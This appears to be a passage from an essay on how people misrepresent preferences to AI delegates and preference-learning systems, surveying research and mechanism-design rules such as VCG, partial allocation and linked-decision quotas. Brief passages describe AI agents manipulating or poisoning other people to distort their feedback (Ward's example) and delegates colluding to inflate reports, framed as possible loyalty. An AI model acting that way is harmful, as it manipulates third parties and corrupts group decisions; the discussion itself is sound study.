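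Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe each run the robot for a trial period on a program of their choice. The robot then adopts the program that most of them chose, or draws one of the three at random if they all chose differently. Chloe values cleaning at 0.5, gardening at 0.4 and cooking at 0.1, and she knows that Anna will choose cooking and Ben gardening. If she cares only about the final program, she should choose gardening, which gets her 0.4 for certain, while choosing cleaning leads to a draw worth 0.33 on average. But if the trial matters to her as much as the final program, she does best to choose honestly, because cleaning gets her 0.83 in total and gardening only 0.80.

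She would still pose if her second choice were closer to her first. Fickinger and colleagues calculate how often this happens with three people and three options, when each person's utilities add up to one. If only the final outcome matters, a third of all possible sets of utilities give someone a reason to pose in some situation. If the trial matters as much as the final outcome, the proportion falls to a ninth. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), an earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, shows that longer trials also make heavy posing less attractive. In the extreme case, any false act loses a person more than she could gain by changing the robot's later behaviour, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

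That condition is hard to meet. In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, one of the two people had a reason to act honestly only when his own demonstration mattered to him over 100 times as much as the robot's later behaviour. With a powerful AI system, the later behaviour is likely to matter much more than the demonstration, because a person who acts unnaturally for a few weeks could influence what the system does for the rest of their life.

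However, k depends on a person's influence as well as on the stakes. If the system's objectives depended on the average preference inferred from billions of people, one person's posing would barely affect them, so a small cost might be enough to keep her honest. The same cost might not deter a movement that could persuade millions of followers to pose together.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters could post offensive messages with almost no consequences for themselves, and within a day they had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where swearing can get them into trouble. But people also misrepresent themselves to their employers, so a chatbot trained on work accounts would learn what is acceptable at work, which may differ from what people want.

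Honest behaviour can also reveal less than an honest report. Suppose Anna values cooking at 0.6 and cleaning at 0.4, and Ben values gardening at 0.6 and cleaning at 0.4. Cleaning has the highest total value, but neither of them would choose it in a single trial. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly, but carrying out an option only the first time each person chooses it. Impatient people then choose options in order of preference, which reveals their rankings. The robot still doesn't learn how strongly they prefer one option to another, so it may miss the best compromise. With M options, the best possible total can be up to roughly √(M log M) times what the robot achieves on average.

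### How people behave when an algorithm is watching

People already adjust their behaviour to influence algorithms. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) analysed how 657 people used a music player that chose songs at random. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes mainly from their likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely mainly on how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 for the second. People who expected personal recommendations afterwards also used the like and dislike buttons more, and skipped more songs within five seconds of the song starting, than people who thought the study was about the general public's tastes.

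Cen and colleagues found only weak evidence that people changed how long they listened to particular songs when they heard that this mattered. This fits the model above, since sitting through an unwanted song takes more effort than clicking a button. But the study did not set out to compare levels of effort, and people may have assumed that algorithms give more weight to likes.

The researchers also asked participants whether they tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used in daily life or hide things from them. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clear descriptions of such behaviour, although this figure varied widely between runs. Some participants ignored songs they liked to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked to get more punk music. An algorithm that took this literally would wrongly infer that the participant liked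 the song, although it would be right about the genre.

This participant posed to make himself understood, much as a client might lie to make up for her delegate's mistakes. None of the participants was bargaining against anyone, and a person who was bargaining would have a stronger reason to mislead. Cen and colleagues did not test whether posing got people better recommendations.

The evidence that choices describe people well comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the experiment mentioned earlier, in which nobody had a reason to misrepresent their preferences. Its 267 subjects each made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. An agent given only the choices correctly predicted 74% of a subject's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions and 65% for one given no information about the subject. Two choices were enough to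 match the accuracy of the instructions if the questions were informative.

But the subjects' bonuses could depend on what the agents chose for them, so they had good reason to want the agents to understand their preferences. The experiment therefore measures how accurately agents infer preferences, not how well they cope with subjects who lie. Its designers were also wary that subjects might use their behaviour to influence the results. When subjects made the later choices, they did not know that the researchers would use them to score the agents, because they might otherwise have chosen whatever made the agents look accurate.

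A client's false statements may still mislead an agent that also observes her behaviour. When a subject's choices and instructions implied different answers, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 that had access to both followed the instructions 67% of the time. A client of such an agent might not need to fake her behaviour, because a few false sentences could often override it.

### Data from before anyone had a reason to pose

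The forum member who proposed AI lawyers also suggested several ways to learn people's true values. One is to use only data from before the AI system gave people a reason to distort it. Anna, for example, can't change how much she cooked last year. The cut-off date must have passed before people hear about it, or they would behave misleadingly until it arrived.

This removes behaviour meant to influence the AI system, but not behaviour meant to influence anyone else. Old credit records include borrowers' attempts to raise their scores, and old music data includes strategic likes. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, people who received no information about the algorithm liked or disliked about three more songs per session than people who were told that listening time mattered. They apparently already had a habit of signalling to algorithms.

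The proposer also wondered whether past data contains enough information. Anna's old kitchen hours show how much she cooked when she had to do it herself, which is weak evidence of how much she would like a robot to cook for her. Few people have ever made a choice that reveals what they would want from a very powerful AI system. Children have almost no record, and adults who spend little time online have much less than those who use their phones constantly.

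People's preferences also change. In the cooking example, the best use of current behaviour left an error of 29%. Old data that accurately recorded what people wanted at the time would do better if later, unpredictable changes accounted for less than 29% of the variation in what people want now. That seems plausible for data a few months old, but much less so for data 20 years old.

Old data is most useful for a decision that people make only once. If the system later updated its objectives using new data, people would have a reason to misrepresent their preferences through their behaviour to influence the update. Without updates, the system would keep acting on preferences that people no longer had.

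### Lie detectors and copies of minds

The proposer also suggests having less powerful AI systems build perfect lie detectors. In the earlier compromise example, Anna gained by telling her delegate that cleaning was worth 0.4 to her when it was really worth 0.9. A perfect detector would catch this lie, and if it caught Ben's lies too, the Nash formula would select cleaning, which both value at 0.9.

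A detector can only compare what Anna says with what she believes. If she isn't sure whether cleaning is worth 0.7 or 0.9 to her, she can pick the figure that suits her without quite lying. She may also deceive herself, for example by dwelling before her interview on every badly cleaned floor she can remember, until she sincerely believes that cleaning is worth only 0.4. The proposer asked whether this kind of self-deception could be detected.

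Behaviour might show whether Anna has really lost interest in cleaning. If she only believes she has, she may still choose it when she has the robot to herself. A delegate that noticed the mismatch could ask her about it or give her statement less weight. But if she knows the delegate looks for mismatches, she has a reason to make her behaviour fit what she said.

A more drastic suggestion is to make an *upload*, a working copy of a person's brain in software, and let the powerful AI system inspect it. In principle, this would reveal lies, posing and self-deception, because the system could examine what drives the person's choices. It could also present the copy with choices the person has never faced. The brain readout in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay would serve the same purpose.

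An inspector would still have to decide which parts of a mind count as preferences. A smoker's brain presumably contains both a craving for cigarettes and a wish to be rid of it, and a complete description of both does not settle which one a delegate should bargain for. Anna would also need a great deal of trust in whoever holds her upload, because they would know the worst deal she would accept, and she would be in a very weak position if Ben's delegate found out.

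### Assumptions about what people could want

Finally, the proposer suggests giving the AI system a *prior*, a set of starting assumptions about human values, that rules out at least the most blatant lies. For example, Anna gained by telling her delegate that fewer than seven hours of the robot's time would be worse than none. A system whose prior reflected how people usually feel about household robots would reject this claim.

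A prior limits how far people can exaggerate, but they can still lie within the plausible range. If the system accepted that some people need at least six hours, Anna could claim to be one of them. A stricter prior would prevent that lie, but it would be wrong about people whose wishes really are unusual. Someone with a rare religious need might have to invent a more ordinary reason to get what she wants, which would give her a new incentive to lie. The people who choose the prior would also gain considerable power over the result.

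*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) uses a prior to deal with a different problem: other people's AI agents can distort a person's behaviour. In Ward's example, two people disagree about which of two vaccines to produce, and each has an AI agent that learns their preference by watching them. One agent can poison the other person so that she gives her own agent no feedback. A bargaining delegate could use subtler methods. Ben's delegate could send Anna restaurant advertisements so that she cooks less and her delegate concludes that she doesn't care about home cooking.

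Ward shows that if a manipulator can make someone behave in any way, and its choice of behaviour does not depend on her preferences, her behaviour reveals nothing about them. The same problem can arise without manipulation if an observer can't tell whether she has been manipulated.

Ward proposes that each agent assume all humans have similar values. Ben's agent could then learn about Ben from Anna's behaviour, so it would have a reason to watch her without interfering. Ward acknowledges that the assumption may be false, and that influencing Anna may be worth more to the agent than anything it could learn from her. In a comment, Rohin Shah objects that the solution is temporary at best, because once Ben's agent has learned all it can about him, it has no further reason not to interfere with Anna. Ward replies that agents might remain uncertain for longer if they allowed for changes in people's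 preferences.

### Changing what one really wants

Past data could also protect against Anna changing her real preferences and then reporting them honestly, which lie detectors and mind inspection would miss. In the earlier division of land and water, her true weight on land was 0.6, and she gained by claiming 0.89. If her true weight became 0.89, the formula would give her the same bundle as the false claim did, with all the water and 44% of the land.

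This bundle is worth 0.66 to her by her old preferences, whereas she would have got 0.50 if she had not changed. By her new preferences it is worth only 0.50, because she now cares less about the water. The change therefore benefits her only by the preferences she has given up. Having trained herself to love land, she may also go on wanting more of it long after the bargain is over.

Most people can't change their preferences at will, but they can influence them by choosing what they read, whom they spend time with and what they practise. Pretending to have a preference may unintentionally create it. If Anna cooks for six hours a week to convince her delegate that she enjoys cooking, she may start to enjoy it.

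Yudkowsky's proposal gives more weight to wishes that are strong and widely shared. A political or religious movement would therefore have a reason to make its members want its goals as intensely as possible, and to raise their children to do the same. The children would sincerely want these goals, and might not know that there was a strategic reason for their upbringing.

Yudkowsky's proposal, however, asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than taking these wishes as they stand. This could undo some deliberate changes to preferences. If Anna remembers why she trained herself to love land, she may decide on reflection that she wants her old preferences back. Wishes that rest on false beliefs would also tend to disappear, including many that a movement had instilled by misinforming its members.

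But the extrapolation starts from the person as she is now. If Anna now loves land for its own sake and is glad that she does, more knowledge may give her no reason to return to her earlier preferences. The proposal also considers what people would want if they were closer to the people they wished they were. Anna wished to be someone who loved land, so the extrapolation might strengthen the preference she acquired for strategic reasons.

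The designers could instead infer each person's preferences from data recorded before anyone had a strategic reason to change them. This would exclude strategic changes, but also sincere ones, such as those of a man who has since become a father or lost his faith. The designers could try to discard only the changes people made to influence the AI system, but people's motives are often mixed, and the motive may belong to somebody else, as when a movement raises children to share its goals.

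If people know the extrapolation method in advance, they can also look for changes that would survive it. Keeping the method secret would make this harder, but then nobody outside the project could check that the designers had extrapolated everyone's wishes fairly.

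## Bargaining rules that make honest reports optimal

A client may have reasons to act out of character, or even to change what she wants, however carefully her delegate studies her behaviour. A designer could instead ask people for their preferences under a rule that never rewards a false answer. Random dictatorship and the median rule are both rules of this kind, but the first ignores compromises and the second needs single-peaked preferences. Other rules can take account of how strongly people feel, because they make each person give something up to influence the outcome.

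### Charging people for their influence

Suppose the shop sells the robot with either a cooking program or a gardening program. Getting cooking instead of gardening is worth $30 to Anna. Getting gardening instead of cooking is worth $20 to Ben and $15 to Chloe. A rule that picks the program with the higher total value would pick gardening, by $35 to $30. But if nobody has to pay, Anna can get cooking by claiming it is worth $1,000 to her.

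The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, or VCG, also picks the program with the higher total, but charges each person for the net loss their report causes the others. Without Ben, cooking would have won 30 to 15. His report costs Anna $30 and gives Chloe a gain of $15, so he pays the difference, $15. Without Chloe, cooking would have won 30 to 20, so she pays $10. Anna's report does not change the result, so she pays nothing.

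Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, give the general formula. If the rule chooses x, a person pays

[the largest total value the others could have had without that person] − [the others' total value for x].

Ben cannot change the first term, because it depends only on what the others report. He therefore wants the rule to choose the x with the largest sum of his own true value and the others' reported values. The rule chooses that x if he reports honestly. If he claims that gardening is worth only $14 to him, cooking wins by $30 to $29, and he loses something worth $20 to avoid paying $15. He pays the same amount for any claim above $15. Anna could win by claiming $40, but she would then pay $35 for something worth $30 to her.

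When people compete for a single object, VCG is the second-price auction. It is strategy-proof, so a delegate only has to pass on its client's report, without guessing what the others will report.

The $25 that Ben and Chloe pay has to leave the group. If the three of them shared it equally, Anna would receive $8.33. She could raise her share to $11 by claiming that cooking is worth $34 to her, because gardening would still win but Ben would pay $19 and Chloe $14.

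This can be an expensive way to find out what people want. After paying, Ben and Chloe are each $5 better off than with cooking, and Anna has lost the program she wanted. If the three had installed cooking without asking anyone, Anna would have been $30 better off than with gardening, and nobody would have paid. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy generally create a budget problem of this kind.

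The loss often shrinks in larger groups. Suppose ten people have Anna's preferences, ten have Ben's and ten have Chloe's. Gardening now wins by 350 to 300, and it would still win if any one person were absent. Nobody pays anything, and nobody can gain by lying.

### Keeping the money in the group

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, like Kenneth Arrow, avoid the budget problem by relaxing strategy-proofness to Bayesian incentive compatibility. Under their *expected-externality* rule, each person pays or receives the average effect of their report on the others, given what everyone believes about the others' preferences. Since one person's payment does not depend on what the others report, the others can receive it without gaining a reason to lie.

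Consider Chloe's bicycle again. Its value to Chloe, v, and its value to Ben, w, are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100. If Ben reports w, he gets the bicycle whenever it is worth less than w to Chloe. On average, this costs her w²/2, so he pays her that amount. If Chloe reports v, Ben gets the bicycle whenever it is worth more than v to him, which benefits him by (1 − v²)/2 on average. He pays her that amount too. These payments favour Chloe, so she also pays him a fixed 1/4, which divides the average gain equally. Altogether, Ben pays Chloe

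1/4 + (w² − v²)/2.

If Ben's true value is w and he reports r, his average gain is wr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is largest when r equals w. A similar calculation shows that Chloe should also be honest. Trade is efficient, and every dollar one pays goes to the other.

The rule can leave one person worse off in a particular case. If the bicycle is worth 0.4 to Chloe and 0.6 to Ben, she sells it to him for only 0.35. If the values are reversed, she keeps the bicycle and Ben still pays her 0.15. The rule is fair to both only on average, so someone who already knows his own value may refuse to take part. Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, argue that governments must compel people to take part when nobody can be excluded from the effects of a decision, as with pollution.

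Honesty also stops being optimal if Ben knows more about Chloe than the rule assumes. Suppose the bicycle is worth 0.6 to him, and he has found out that it is worth 0.3 to her. If he reports honestly, he pays 0.385, but if he reports 0.31, he still gets the bicycle and pays only 0.253. Under VCG, this knowledge would not help him. AI delegates may make this problem worse, because a capable delegate will look for information about the other side, and its beliefs are then unlikely to match those the designer used to set the payments.

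### Whose money counts

VCG and the expected-externality rule both measure preferences in money. If everyone would give up 1% of their annual income to get the policy they prefer, a person who earns $100,000 has as much influence as ten people who earn $10,000 each. A designer could give more weight to poorer people's reports and adjust the payments to match, but people would then have a reason to understate their income.

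The argument for honesty also assumes that Ben can pay his bill. If he has only $10, he may lose gardening even though it is worth more to him than the $15 it would cost. And it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him whichever program wins, which is reasonable for household robots but less so for a decision that could make some people much richer or poorer.

Some people would not accept certain outcomes for any amount of money. If Anna felt this way about an AI system that suppressed her religion, her honest report of the harm would have no upper limit. If the designer accepts that report, she can block the system, but she may owe the others far more than she owns. If the designer limits her report to what she can pay, a rich opponent can outbid her and have the system adopted.

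Payment rules also need someone to collect the payments. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider payments plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for AI models, but point out that open-source and decentralised systems often lack an authority that could enforce them. They study which delegates people choose, rather than what people tell their delegates. In a game based on bargaining results for 13 language models, the two clients' own choices led to a poor combination of models. Vouchers for using the models that the platform recommended raised the clients' total payoff by about 30% and cost about 10% of the original total.

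A platform can check which model a client uses before giving her a voucher, but it can't check in the same way whether she has told the model the truth. To reward honesty, it needs payments that depend only on reports and outcomes, as in VCG.

Giving everyone 100 tokens instead of using real money would remove the advantage of the rich. But if the tokens are worthless after the decision, Ben loses nothing by bidding all 100 for gardening, whether he cares about it a little or a lot.

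### Withholding part of each share

A designer can also make honest reports optimal by withholding part of what people are dividing. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) proposes a *partial allocation* rule that starts with the Nash solution and then withholds part of each person's share. The more a person's presence harms the others, the more the rule withholds from that person.

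For example, if Anna and Ben report honestly when dividing their land and water, the Nash formula gives Anna a utility of 0.50 and Ben 0.75. Without Anna, Ben would have everything, worth 1 to him. Her presence reduces his utility to 75% of that, so she keeps 75% of her Nash share. Ben's presence reduces her utility from 1 to 0.50, so he keeps half of his Nash share. Both end up with a utility of 0.375.

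Under partial allocation, Anna ends up with her own utility from the Nash division multiplied by Ben's reported utility. If she tells the truth, the Nash formula maximises exactly this product, so honesty is best for her. When she claimed a weight of 0.89 on land, the Nash formula gave her a bundle worth 0.66 to her and reduced Ben's utility to 0.51. Partial allocation would let her keep only 51% of that bundle, leaving her with about 0.335. With more people, the rule multiplies a person's utility by everyone else's and divides the result by a number that the person cannot affect, so honesty remains best whatever the others report.

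| | Anna's true utility | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash formula, both honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nash formula, Anna lies | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Partial allocation, both honest | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Partial allocation, Anna lies | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| Equal split of land and water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, the rule withholds a quarter of the water and 46% of the land. Anna and Ben would both do better if they each took half of everything regardless of their preferences, which also gives them no reason to lie. Partial allocation works better when tastes differ more. If Anna's weights were 0.1 for land and 0.9 for water, the Nash formula would give her all the water and Ben all the land. Each would get 0.9 before the rule withheld a tenth of each share, and 0.81 after.

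*Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a two-person mechanism that computes a partial allocation and a consensus division, such as an equal split, and uses whichever gives the higher total utility. When utilities are linear and add up to one, the partial allocation gives both people equal utility, and so does an equal split. They therefore agree on which is better, so choosing between the two gives neither person a reason to lie.

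Cole and colleagues prove that partial allocation gives each of two people at least half the utility of their Nash share. For any number of people with equal bargaining weights, each gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of that utility. The worst case is a single good that everyone wants. If the rule divided the robot's ten hours between two people who value every hour equally, each would get 2.5 hours and the robot would be idle for the other five.

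Cole and colleagues show that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee each of n people more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the utility they would get from their Nash share. This limit is three-quarters for two people and approaches one half as the group grows.

They also propose a different rule for large groups that divide a few popular goods. A privatisation in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s inspired it, in which over 90% of eligible citizens bought vouchers and used them to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. If everyone has an equal budget in a token market, and even the cheapest good costs 20 people's combined budgets, the rule guarantees each person at least 95% of the utility of their Nash share.

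These results assume that people care only about their own bundle, so withholding some of Anna's water affects only Anna. When an outcome is shared, the rule can't withhold part of it from one person alone. In the earlier compromise, the robot cleans the house, which Anna and Ben both value at 0.9. Without Anna, Ben would choose gardening, worth 1 to him, so the rule would let Anna keep only 90% of her benefit. But if the robot stops cleaning for part of the week to reduce Anna's benefit, Ben loses too.

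A powerful AI system might also produce things that people use separately, such as income or computing time, and a designer could withhold some of those to deter people who want them from misreporting. This would have little effect on someone who mainly wants the AI to convert other people to his religion.

### Rationing strong claims

Tokens work better when people have to spread them over many decisions, because a token Ben spends on gardening can't be spent on anything else. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) replaces payments with a quota on what people may claim.

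Suppose Anna and Ben have to settle 100 separate yes-or-no questions about their household. For each of them, getting the preferred answer to a question is worth either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Where they disagree, the rule favours whoever claims to feel more strongly, and a coin toss decides if their claims are equal. With only one question, both would always claim to feel strongly. With 100, the rule's designer can require each of them to mark 50 questions as strong and 50 as weak.

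Half of Ben's claims are now weak. In a disagreement, a strong claim by Anna therefore wins 75% of the time and a weak one 25%. Suppose she expects to disagree with him about two questions, one worth 2 to her and one worth 1. If she marks them honestly, she gets

2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.75

on average. If she swaps the marks, she gets 1.25. Without a quota, both would always claim to feel strongly, and coin tosses would bring her 1.5. The quota does not require either of them to judge whether Anna's strong feelings are stronger than Ben's. It only makes her compare her own wishes with one another.

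In Jackson and Sonnenschein's general version, people must report each possible preference, including which answer they favour, as often as it is expected to occur. The mechanism then decides each question by the rule the designer would have used if everyone were honest, provided that rule is efficient. As the number of questions grows, the loss per question from private information approaches zero. Someone who is as honest as the quota allows gets almost the intended utility, whatever the others do.

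The quota sometimes forces people to lie. If Anna feels strongly about 54 of the 100 questions, she has to mark four of them as weak. On average she would have to misstate about 4% of her answers with 100 questions and 0.4% with 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein find that the share of forced lies falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected the paper's bound on lies to a looser one, but the theorem still holds.

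Linking decisions can even overcome the inefficiency described by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a seller whose value for an object is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and a buyer whose value is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose Chloe, the seller, and Ben, the buyer, bargain over 500 such objects at once, and each must report each of their five possible values for exactly 100 objects. If Chloe overstates her value for one object, she has to understate it for another. They trade whenever Ben's reported value is higher, at a price halfway between the two reports, and nearly all the worthwhile trades take place. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined version in which the remaining loss shrinks exponentially as the number of objects grows.

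All 500 objects might happen to be worth at least 0.7 to Chloe, and trading under the quota would then make her worse off. Jackson and Sonnenschein let people withdraw after seeing the results, but only from the whole package. If Chloe could withdraw from single trades, she could misreport some of her values and then cancel the trades that went badly.

The quota also works only if people don't know too much about one another. Suppose Anna learns that Ben agrees with her about the question worth 2 and disagrees about the one worth 1. She will get her way on the first question whatever she claims, so her strong mark is wasted there. If she moves it to the second question, her average rises from 2.25 to 2.75. Anna's delegate could make this change if it knew as much as she did. But if the delegates can all predict where people agree, their marks no longer show how strongly their clients feel.

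The designer must also know how often people feel strongly. If Anna feels strongly about 80 questions out of 100, a quota of 50 prevents her from reporting 30 of those strong preferences. If the designer gives her a larger quota because she says she needs it, she has a reason to say so even when she does not need it.

Like the median rule, a quota suits an AI system's objectives only if they divide into independent questions. One issue may also matter more than all the others combined. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that a quota also works over time if people are patient enough, so it could help a household or company whose delegates negotiate every week. It would help much less with a one-time decision.

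### When one person hardly matters

In a large market, one buyer has little influence on prices, so she gains little by misreporting to change them. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this into a standard for judging rules. A rule meets the standard if, in a large enough market, an honest report is approximately the best one for someone who treats prices, or similar statistics, as beyond her influence.

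In the token market for land and water, adding a few buyers can remove the incentive to lie. When Anna and Ben were the only buyers, Anna's best lie raised her true utility from 0.50 to about 0.66. Suppose two people with Anna's preferences and two with Ben's divide two plots of land and two wells. If everyone else is honest, Anna's best lie raises her utility only to 0.507. With three or more people of each kind, she can't gain by misstating her weights, because if she pretends to want more land, the other people who share her tastes buy the cheaper water.

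But a large group does not remove the incentive to lie if a person's report also determines her own bill. In the flood barrier example, the size of the town only made it safer for a household to understate its value. An auction in which winners pay their own bids has the same problem. Even if Ben cannot change the lowest winning bid, he wants to bid as little above it as he can. If all winners paid the same price, he would have no such reason to understate his value.

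A small incentive to lie can also matter if lying takes no effort. Suppose a million people set the temperature of a public building by each reporting their ideal, and the rule averages all reports between 10 and 30 degrees. Chloe, whose ideal is 23, can raise the average by seven millionths of a degree by claiming 30. She would probably not bother, but her delegate could do it automatically. If every delegate did, the result would no longer reflect people's ideals accurately.

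### Coalitions and duplicate delegates

VCG is strategy-proof, so no one gains by lying alone, but two people who lie together can defeat it. Suppose Ben and Chloe each claim that gardening is worth $31 to them. If either were absent, gardening would still beat cooking by $31 to $30, so neither has to pay. Together they save $25. The same lie would work even if gardening were worth only $1 to each of them, in which case Anna would lose $30 and they would gain $2 in total.

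This can happen even if both of them have truthfully told their delegates what gardening is worth, because the delegates can agree to inflate their claims together. A loyal delegate might consider this its duty. The designer would have to prevent the delegates from communicating or from making deals about their reports.

Quotas on linked decisions resist coalitions better, at least in theory. When more than two people take part, Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule checks whether different people's claims are too closely related and, if they are, replaces some of them with random claims. The most any coalition can gain then approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. But this check assumes that honest people's preferences are independent. Members of the same family or religion often want the same things, so the check could flag their honest reports as collusion.

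Ben can also get gardening for free without persuading Chloe to collude. He can register a second delegate under a false name and have both delegates claim that gardening is worth $31.

Other rules are open to the same trick. Under the Nash formula, if Anna and Ben value every hour of the robot's time equally, each gets five hours. If Anna registers twice, the formula splits the time three ways and she gets 6⅔ hours. Partial allocation reduces her gain but does not remove it. Anna and Ben get 2.5 hours each with one delegate apiece, but if Anna registers a second delegate, she gets almost 3 hours and Ben gets about 1.5. In a random dictatorship, a second registration gives her a second chance of being drawn.

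The designer therefore has to make sure each person has only one delegate that counts. This is easy for a household. For everyone on Earth, it would require a reliable register, and whoever kept the register could add invented people or leave out real ones. Mind uploads would make it even harder to decide who should be on it. If someone made a hundred copies of herself, each copy might have a reasonable claim to its own delegate.

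### Misreporting by mistake

People sometimes misreport even when they can't gain by it. Many medical and academic matching systems use *deferred acceptance*, in which each applicant ranks the programs and applies to the first one on her list. Each program provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to the next program on their lists. A program can drop someone it has kept if an applicant it prefers arrives later. An applicant therefore loses nothing by listing an unlikely favourite first, because if it rejects her, her chances at the next program are as good as if she had listed that one first.

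Many applicants misreport their preferences even when honesty is the best strategy. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) studied 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the American match for hospital training posts. They gave the students a similar matching task with real money at stake, in which honesty was the best strategy, and 23% misreported their preferences.

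Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found mistakes of the same kind in Israel's real match for graduate psychology programs. Applicants could rank the same place separately with and without funding. Some ranked it higher without funding, although the money came with no conditions. They may have thought asking for less would improve their chances.

If Ben understates the value of gardening under VCG because he mistakenly expects to pay whatever he claims, he may lose a program he could have had at a price he was willing to pay.

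An AI adviser could help by recognising the rule and explaining that honest reporting is best. Dube's second-price test suggests that current models can at least recognise the rule in a simple case. If a delegate submitted the report itself, its client would not need to understand the rule.

But a delegate can only pass on the preferences it is given. An applicant who believes she has no chance at the best hospital may leave it off the list she gives her delegate, just as she would have left it off a list she submitted herself. A good delegate could ask whether she would accept a place there, but a bad one could introduce a mistake of its own, such as halving the value its client reports even in a second-price auction.
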